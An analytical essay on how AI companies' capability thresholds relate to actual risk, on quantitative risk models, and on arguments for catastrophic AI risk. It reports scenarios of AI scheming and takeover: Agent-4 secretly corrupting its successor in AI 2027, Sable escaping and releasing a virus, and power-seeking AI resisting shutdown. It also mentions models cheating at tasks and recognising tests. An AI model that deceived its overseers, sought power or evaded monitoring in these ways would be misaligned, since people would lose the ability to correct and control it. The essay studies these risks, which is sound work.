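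Outsiders can follow business adoption through regular surveys, but they depend on what a few companies choose to disclose to know how fast research is moving. In the joint statement, both camps asked for the public to be told quickly about the latest capabilities and safety incidents. They also said they were working together on measures that could show early on which of their two predicted futures is unfolding.

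## Whether published AI threat models treat capability as risk

AI companies write safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous abilities. Most rely on capability thresholds, the levels of tested ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

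A company can use a threshold as a signal to add protection without estimating how likely the harm is. If it treats the test result as a measure of the danger, it repeats the mistake of the British planners who assumed every ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties.

### What three companies' thresholds cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

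Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cyber attacks if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this wording with that of other companies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

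The table shows which links between an ability and a harm each threshold covers.

| Link | Anthropic, biological | OpenAI, cyber (High) | Google DeepMind, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Help with making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Automating attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | Uplift with high-impact attacks |
| Actor | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Not stated |
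| Access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Use | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by "expected harm" |
| Defences | Not stated | Partly, since targets are "reasonably hardened" | Implied by "expected harm" |
| Damage | Potentially catastrophic | Not stated | Severe |

Anthropic's threat model is the most complete, but it leaves out how many people would attempt an attack, which was also the weakest input in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. The policy does cover access and defences elsewhere. Anthropic plans to filter what the model will answer and secure it against theft, and it recommends that every developer argue that neither its products nor a stolen model would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

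Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a test score alone can't show that a model has crossed such a threshold. Someone also has to estimate who would use the model and what would stop them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google DeepMind reviews a detailed safety argument before it releases a model that has reached a relevant threshold. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

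OpenAI's threshold is the closest of the three to pure capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the threshold requires "automating" attacks, although AI might make human attackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. The objection is slightly too strong, because the threshold lists automation as only one way of removing bottlenecks. But an evaluator looking for something concrete to test would probably test automation.

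The beta version of OpenAI's framework, from late 2023, rated each model's "level of risk", and OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version instead calls its levels High Capability and Critical Capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The new names are more accurate because the tests measure capability.

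Meta starts with an outcome, such as an automated break-in at a company whose software is fully up to date, and then describes a scenario in which the attack costs much less than hiring criminals to do it. OpenAI's wording doesn't include this comparison with what an attacker could already buy. But to decide whether a model could produce the outcome, Meta tests whether it can solve hacking-competition problems as well as a professional, which covers only one of the several steps in the threat model.

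### Thresholds that depend on use

Two rows under "Capability or usage threshold" in Anthropic's table depend on more than what a model can do in a test. One covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisation using them. It applies only if people rely heavily on the systems, and the systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act alone and deceive. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a chatbot.

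The other row concerns automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. This second condition measures an effect, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled bears directly on it. The threshold has been hard to define. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic revised the wording in July partly to clarify that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools helped greatly but overall progress stayed constant.

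The threshold for novel biological weapons defines the actor and the comparison unusually precisely. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates that could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that had only the best AI of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

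The table has no row for cyber attacks, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic covers cyber offence separately, in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts model capabilities into tiers. Anyone who read only the better-known policy would miss the danger that has most affected how the company releases its models.

### Persuasion, dropped by one company and added by another

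In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks. The company said the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had to watch for the extreme case. The old Critical level for persuasion had described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

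Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. Here too, the expected harm must be severe.

OpenAI clearly did not treat capability as risk when it stopped tracking an ability that was still improving. The decision is defensible because distribution seems to have limited AI propaganda more than ability has, but that is true of present models and present ways of reaching people. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of users every week does not have the distribution problem that limits a political campaign. OpenAI could have kept measuring the ability without claiming that it was dangerous yet. Google DeepMind has done this for other risks since April 2026, using "tracked" levels below its main thresholds.

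### The December 2025 scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

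Under the criteria, a company that identifies a risk should model how the risk turns into a harm. It should then use the model to justify its thresholds, by showing that the safeguards required at each level of danger keep the remaining risk below a stated maximum. The median score was 16 percent for identifying risks and 17 percent for analysing and evaluating them.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the maximum risk it would accept. Their frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company that set a similar limit would have to estimate how often its model leads to harm, which no capability test can measure.

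These scores assess companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. SaferAI also promotes quantitative risk modelling, so its criteria favour a practice it wants companies to adopt. Anthropic's 34 percent must refer to an earlier policy, because the company completely rewrote its policy in February 2026.

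The rewrite partly addressed the criticism. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that considers capabilities, threat models and safeguards together and assesses the remaining risk. Anthropic says on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not list a probability among their required contents. The rewrite also weakened a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

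### Capability level as an explicit proxy

A 2025 proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get explicitly recommends that developers use a model's capability level as a proxy for real-world risk. The levels come from the British AI Security Institute and run from 0, for no cyber skills, to 6, for the skills of a well-resourced state. The proposal recommends giving fewer people access to models at higher levels. It justifies the proxy on practical grounds, since a proper risk assessment would need a threat model for each kind of attack, including how cheaply attackers could adopt the AI, what resources each side has and how much damage would follow.

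This is a sensible way to make a first decision about access, and the rest of the proposal considers in detail which defenders should get it. But the proxy is crude, because a model that scores 5 in one area and 2 in another counts as a 5, whichever area is the strong one. The proposal also suggests that safeguards can lower a model's capability level, which is true of some, such as removing knowledge in training. A filter that refuses dangerous requests changes who can use an ability but doesn't remove it, so a thief who copied the model and removed the filter would have the model's full capability.

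*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Whether a higher benchmark score leads to harm depends on the particular attackers, targets and defences involved, so judging risk by capability alone can overstate or understate it. Several of the paper's contributors developed the two modelling methods it compares and are likely to think more modelling is needed, but the paper describes how far both methods are from working.

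### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's alternative:

1. Choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their example lists give 560 combinations, so they keep only the most plausible and informative.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.
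3. Estimate each number without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range thousands of times to get a range for the total.

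This simplified example uses invented figures for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Suppose that without AI a group breaks into 10 percent of its targets, spreads through half of those networks and collects payment from a fifth of the victims whose networks it controls. Its chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent. If the experts think that a model able to solve a certain benchmark task would raise the first two figures to 15 and 60 percent, the estimated chance of success becomes 1.8 percent.

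| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 times |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $84 million | 4.2 times |

The damage quadruples even though no single factor doubles. If better defences brought the break-in rate back down to 10 percent, the total would fall to $56 million, even if the same criminals were still using the same AI model.

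Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine cyber scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers. These results are useful because setting a capability threshold usually involves assumptions about which factors raise risk and which attackers AI helps most. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

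That advice is wise because of how the estimates were produced. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models acting as experts did so for the others. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models tended to predict smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

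The baseline has somewhat better support. In one check, SaferAI secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. However, the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare against.

The step from benchmark scores to risk is the weakest part of the method. SaferAI also considered incident reports and trials with human participants, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap, available for many models and slower to go out of date. People use capability as a proxy for risk for much the same reasons. The method improves on that by making experts say how a score leads to damage, but their answers are still guesses. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 gave inconsistent answers to a similar question.

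### Bayesian networks

In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using probabilities differently, in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes, so new evidence about one item changes the estimates for the others. They apply it to phishing, where the items include how convincing the messages are, how many the attackers can send and how well the defences work.

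Here is a tiny network with invented figures, in which the success of a phishing message depends on whether the attacker uses AI and whether the target has good filters:

| | Good filters | Poor filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 1% | 3% |
| Attacker with AI | 2% | 9% |

If half of attackers use AI and 70 percent of targets have good filters, 2.85 percent of messages succeed. If good filters spread to 90 percent of targets, the figure falls to 1.95 percent. The risk drops by about a third while the model's capability stays the same, so a threshold based on this calculation could change with adoption and defence as well as test scores.

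The two approaches are closer mathematically than they sound, because both use Bayesian networks. The main difference is that SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step to estimate yearly damage, while Jackson and colleagues ask whether the whole situation has reached the point where a company or government should act, so they include defences and other conditions directly in the network.

Their approach needs twice as many probabilities for each yes-or-no cause added to an item. An item with three causes needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which nobody has measured. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers changing tactics in response to a defence that was itself a response to earlier attacks. SaferAI's step-by-step scenarios have a similar weakness, since each is a snapshot.

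Both methods are also vulnerable to correlated errors. If each of the four factors in the ransomware example could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the total might be wrong by a factor of about four. But if the experts had overestimated AI's usefulness in general, all four factors could be double their true values, which would make the total 16 times too high. Jackson and colleagues report in the workshop paper that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

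### Checking the models against observed harm

Murray and colleagues say somebody should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no change. Most capability thresholds can't be tested this way because they don't predict an amount of harm.

The test is difficult in practice, even for cybercrime. The workshop paper notes that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped, and that attacks made without AI will become hard to find as everyone adopts it. Researchers could then no longer observe the baseline in the second column of the ransomware table. A rise in damage could also have other causes, such as more valuable targets, and a prediction can fail because defenders acted on it.

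Checking the factors separately would be better. In the ransomware example, a total of $84 million could be right because two large errors cancelled out, but data on the number of attempts and the share that succeeded would reveal those errors. Decoy servers already count attempts, and insurers have records of payments. The modellers would have to publish their expected values and assumed defences in advance, and not change them afterwards.

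There is nothing comparable to count for catastrophes. A long period without biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk before AI, as Murray and colleagues point out, but it is little evidence about the effect of an ability that AI gained last year. Modellers can still test which assumptions change the answer most, or compare models built in different ways. Agreement between the models would be reassuring only if they didn't all rely on the same few experts.

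Another problem with using such models to set limits is that each covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include. The workshop participants therefore suspected that many of them give a lower bound on the total risk, whereas a company deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs an upper bound.

### When a capability threshold is good enough

The best defence of capability thresholds is that developers can apply them before there is evidence of how criminals would use a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. Evidence of how criminals would use Astra could not have existed then, and trials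 with human users are also slow.

A trigger also doesn't have to be a forecast of how much harm will follow. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, describes thresholds as points that bring extra scrutiny or safeguards.

Whether this is enough depends on the cost of responding. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth having if

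cost < 0.5 × yearly probability of the attack × $100 billion

A safeguard that costs $10 million a year pays for itself if the annual probability of an AI-assisted epidemic is above 0.02 percent. Righetti's estimate ranged from 0.15 to 13 percent, and every figure in that range justifies the safeguard. The company can therefore add it as soon as the model passes the threshold, without waiting for experts to agree on the probability. Withholding the model altogether would cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits, which is justified only if the probability is above 4 percent. That decision depends on where in Righetti's range the true probability lies, and therefore on who would try to cause an epidemic and who would stop them.

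The defence is therefore strong for filters, monitoring and better security, but much weaker for pausing development or withholding a model from people who would use it to repair software. It also doesn't establish when a company has done enough, because that requires estimating how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which depends on the rest of the chain.

Capability is also becoming harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Workshop participants also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. A threshold that depends on the judgement of the company's own staff loses much of its advantage over a risk model, in which outsiders can at least see where judgement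 was used.

Some harms occur without triggering a capability threshold. Fraud can grow because millions of people get cheap access to mediocre models, none of which would cross a threshold designed for the most advanced ones. The 2026 break-ins by AI models happened during tests, which developers use to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the forum post on OpenAI's framework, misuse is fairly low-stakes for models that companies run on their own computers, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw access. A developer that has published a model's files can't do that, so it would need to act at a lower level of capability, with even less evidence about what people will do with the model.

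## Which parts of AI risk arguments depend on the mechanism

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic think the mechanism hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this with a chess analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, because they would need to be at least as good at chess as it is, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. They think that nobody can likewise foresee exactly what a superintelligent AI would do, but that the smarter it is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

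If they are right, a forecaster could be wrong about who builds the system, who uses it and how it does its damage, and still be right about the outcome. The Air Staff's forecast of deaths from bombing depended on the accuracy of its steps, because officials calculated the total from them. A prediction that Stockfish will beat a person is based on its record against people, so it doesn't depend on predicting how Stockfish will win.

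This works in chess because the two sides are already playing against each other, the stronger player's skill is enough to decide the game, and the weaker player can't change the rules. The real world may lack any of these features.

### How far the chess argument carries

Stockfish always plays to win, but an AI system is in a contest with people only if it pursues a goal they don't share. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the usual reason to expect such a contest. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well and has the wrong goals has a reason to take power and to resist anyone who tries to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

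The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that current models are opponents in this sense. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he describes their failures as "bounded misalignment". He means that a model may cheat at a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He accepts that more capable models might start scheming. Barak works at OpenAI, so he has a stake in the question.

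Chess games in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces have been a good test of the second feature, a decisive advantage in skill. Bots run by the Leela Chess Zero project had played just over a million such games by 6 December 2025. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program beats grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games when it starts without a rook. When it starts without its queen in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered a prize to the first player to finish ahead with at least ten wins, and the organiser expected that winning it would take one of the world's top grandmasters.

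These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since skill makes up for far more lost material than most chess players would have guessed. The program's record may be slightly inflated, because *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on a related bot, suggests that people who start winning consistently stop playing or move on to a harder handicap. But the results also show that a big enough handicap cancels a huge advantage in skill, so predicting the winner requires knowing the handicap. An AI system would start without factories, armies or legal rights, and it would run on computers in somebody else's building. Nobody knows whether greater skill could overcome that handicap.

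Chess also has no luck and no hidden information. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that where the world is chaotic, greater intelligence may help only on average over a long time and may not decide any single contest. Someone far cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year from now any better. This is a fair point about prediction, but a clever planner can choose plans that don't depend on the weather.

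People also can't rely on an AI having blind spots. *Generalisation isn’t actually that important* describes a blocked chess position that humans easily see is a draw but Stockfish judges to be winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone, because opponents can rarely steer a game into such a position.

AI differs most from chess in the third feature. Someone losing to Stockfish can't take away its pieces, bring in a second program or switch off the computer halfway through, but people can do all of these to an AI system. Barak adds that if defenders have much more computing power than attackers and use it well, the stronger player may be on their side. The reply is that people must notice the contest while they can still act, and that the AI may also change the rules. In Barak's summary of the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so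 that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories.

The chess argument is strong if a system far more capable than people is free to act and has goals that conflict with theirs. It provides no evidence about whether anyone will build such a system, give it that freedom or fail to revoke that freedom in time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report covers that earlier part. It estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true. The last column shows what each premise is mainly about.

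| | Premise | Probability | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how to gain power | 65% | Capability |
| 2 | They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Adoption |
| 3 | Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technical difficulty and adoption |
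| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Adoption and social response |
| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Social response |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Multiplying them gives the total:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell whether the expected capability or the expected response changed.

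Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves testing and gains influence in the real world, even if it only gives instructions that people follow. This includes companies that let a model run their own research, as well as those that sell one as a product. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out during testing.

Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that people don't usually adopt dangerous machines. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, and there would be few crashes. He therefore worries less about systems that obviously misbehave than about systems that work well enough to be profitable but have faults that are hidden or will appear only later. A company may also accept a small risk because most of the harm would fall on others.

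Carlsmith puts the chance of more than $1 trillion in damage at 65 percent rather than higher, largely because smaller accidents should come first and make companies and governments more careful. After damage on that scale, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, people could still recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and fewer countries had nuclear weapons by 2021 than Carlsmith would have expected. However, AI might improve too fast for anybody to learn from accidents, careful companies might lose business to reckless ones, and a deployed system might hide its aims for years.

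The next table varies the probabilities of premises 4 and 5, which depend most on how people respond. The figures in the top and bottom rows are invented.

| Probabilities of premises 4 and 5 | Total if premise 1 has a 65% chance | Total if premise 1 is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% (poor response) | 14% | 22% |
| 65% and 40% (Carlsmith) | 5% | 8% |
| 30% and 10% (good response) | 0.6% | 0.9% |

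If the capability arrives as forecast, Carlsmith's total rises only from 5 to 8 percent, while changing the expected response changes the total by a factor of 24. These ranges are arbitrary, but Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for all the premises also produced totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

### The objection to long chains

Yudkowsky has long argued that calculations like Carlsmith's understate dangers. The standard example, described in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to less than 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. At 50 percent each, the last two stages would have left him a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 75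 percent, and he won the nomination.

The probability of each stage should be conditional on all the earlier ones having happened. Jeff Kaufman's post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that even people who know this rarely update far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages. For example, a candidate who has won several primaries is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so is more likely to win the next.

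The same problem could affect the premises about social response. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies turn out to be careful or careless (all figures are invented). If they are careful, AI has a 20 percent chance of doing enormous damage, and that damage has a 10 percent chance of growing into a complete loss of control. If they are careless, the figures are 90 and 80 percent. The averages are 55 and 45 percent, and multiplying them gives 25 percent. The correct answer is 37 percent:

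0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.37

Enormous damage would be evidence that the people in charge were careless, so the chance that they would fail again should rise from 45 to 67 percent.

Carlsmith knew of this objection. The report states the conditions explicitly, gives one premise a probability of 95 percent, and includes a version with three premises:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

This is close to the original total, but it is a weak check because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding this kind of reasoning altogether, which goes too far because a single overall guess can contain the same mistakes, and nobody else can see where they are.

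Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a different complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith's framing biases readers toward low estimates because Carlsmith asks how the world might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would instead ask how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes four separate successes, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting there is 41 percent.

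Either way of dividing up the problem can be right, depending on the mechanism. A catastrophe requires many failures in a row, as in Carlsmith's argument, if people can notice a mistake and recover at several points. But if one unnoticed mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, people have to succeed many times in a row to stay safe. How readily people could correct a powerful AI system therefore matters more than the number of premises in an argument about the danger.

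### Wrong numbers and missing routes

An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out a way for the harm to happen, and adjusting the probabilities on the listed steps won't fix that. Carlsmith calls the 5 percent a lower bound for this reason. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or a system might escape before anyone decides to deploy it. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which AI does what a malicious person wants.

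If two routes are independent and have probabilities of 5 and 3 percent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 7.9%

If someone then proves that the first route is impossible, 3 percent remains. A critic who refutes one story about how AI could cause a disaster therefore removes only that story's share of the risk, without showing how large the rest is.

Real routes often share causes, which breaks the independence assumption. Suppose both routes require governments to supervise AI badly, and that this has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, the first route has a 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe and the second has a 30 percent chance. Each route's overall probability is still 5 or 3 percent, but the total is lower because the two overlap:

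0.10 × [1 − (0.5 × 0.7)] = 6.5%

Because the routes share a cause, the effect of a refutation depends on what it refutes. A technical discovery that blocks only the first route leaves a risk of 3 percent, as before. Evidence that supervision is good removes both routes, while evidence that it is bad raises the second from 3 to 30 percent. Anyone who claims to have refuted an AI risk argument should therefore say whether the fault is in one route or in a condition that several routes share.

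*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up many routes can also exaggerate a danger, because slightly overestimating the probability of each one produces a very large total. Ten independent routes at 2 percent each give 18 percent, but at 5 percent each they give 40 percent. People who call a risk "disjunctive", meaning it has many possible routes, rarely calculate the total probability.

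Engineers work backwards from a harm to find routes to it that they have missed. As Jackson and colleagues explain, nuclear engineers start a fault tree with an event such as damage to the reactor core and trace every combination of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The method assumes that someone can list most of the possible failures beforehand. This is a reasonable assumption for a reactor, but the failures are much harder to list for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

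Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a crisis before anyone builds it. Capability-based models nearly always leave out this route, which doesn't require the capability at all. It would resemble a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A nuclear state that expected a rival's AI to make its weapons useless might be tempted to use them first, even if the forecast was wrong. There is little evidence about how likely this is, but people do react to forecasts, as when more than a million left London around the outbreak of war in 1939.

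### Four arguments compared

The main AI risk arguments depend on the mechanism in different places.

| Argument | Premise that needs wide adoption | Premise that one developer could make true | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | None for the attack, though defences have to spread | A capable model reaches an attacker | Attackers with the best models still can't carry out the physical steps, or defences stop them |
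| Loss of control starting with internal use | None at first | AI builds its own successors, and they become harder to control | Each generation is easier to supervise than the last |
| Gradual loss of human influence | AI replaces most human work and decisions | None | People keep their income and political power after AI can do most jobs |
| Accidents in deployed systems | Many organisations depend on AI | One faulty model or update reaches all of them | Serious failures become rarer faster than use grows |

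#### Deliberate misuse

A lone attacker needs only one capable model, which a single developer can supply by publishing the model's files or letting somebody steal them. The rest of the argument depends on the kind of attack. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because it makes fixing software cheap and can give a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. But attackers may adopt AI sooner.

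For biological attacks, Barak thinks many people may be able to get the materials and equipment, so information is more of an obstacle than it is for nuclear weapons. He doesn't expect companies to be able to block access to that information forever, because freely available models keep improving. He thinks refusals by AI models mainly allow time for better virus detection, faster vaccines and checks on DNA orders.

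If trained people using the best models still failed in a laboratory trial, that would be strong evidence against the biological version of this argument. The trial would have to be repeated for each new generation of models, and it would not reduce concern about computer attacks, which have no laboratory stage.

#### Loss of control starting with internal use

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research, and uses it internally to develop the next one. Each new agent helps to build and align its successor, and the researchers come to rely on agents they can't fully check. Eventually Agent-4, which has its own goals, secretly makes sure that Agent-5 is even less loyal to its makers. None of this requires customers to buy the models. Wide adoption matters only later, when the government and the army start to depend on the system.

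Whether this route is real depends little on the scenario's dates. Progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but a slower version of the same sequence would end in the same place. In early 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading raised a better objection, that the public seemed to be getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them, which would leave little time for a secret lead. But in April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release.

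Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it doesn't rely on one sudden jump in ability. He suggests treating misalignment as something that either grows or shrinks as AI takes over more of its own development, since it is very unlikely to stay exactly the same. In a simple version, each generation's misalignment is a fixed multiple of the last:

misalignment after *n* generations = starting misalignment × *r*ⁿ

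After ten generations, misalignment is about six times as large if *r* is 1.2 and about a tenth as large if *r* is 0.8. Barak is optimistic that developers can keep *r* below 1 with enough effort, but admits this "remains to be seen".

Developers could estimate *r* by planting sabotage in their own research and measuring how often monitors catch it with each new generation of models. A steadily rising detection rate would be strong evidence against the *AI 2027* route, unless the models had learned to recognise the tests.

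#### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for human labour has been about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, companies and states will no longer need them, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

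Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version from a severe one. In the mild version, people grow richer through investments or government payments but lose control of where the economy is going. In the severe version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

This argument depends on adoption more than any of the others. No single developer can bring about the outcome it describes, or prevent it by being cautious. Surveys showing that few firms have handed over much of their work to AI are therefore good evidence that the process has not gone far. But they don't show how far it will go, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

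Jedlička's main criticism is that the feedback in this account runs only one way. In it, lost economic power leads to lost political power, which leads to further economic losses, and society slides toward disaster "without meaningful opposition". In practice, people strike, vote, boycott and riot. Barak similarly thinks that a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy, because the government would have to act if its voters were suffering.

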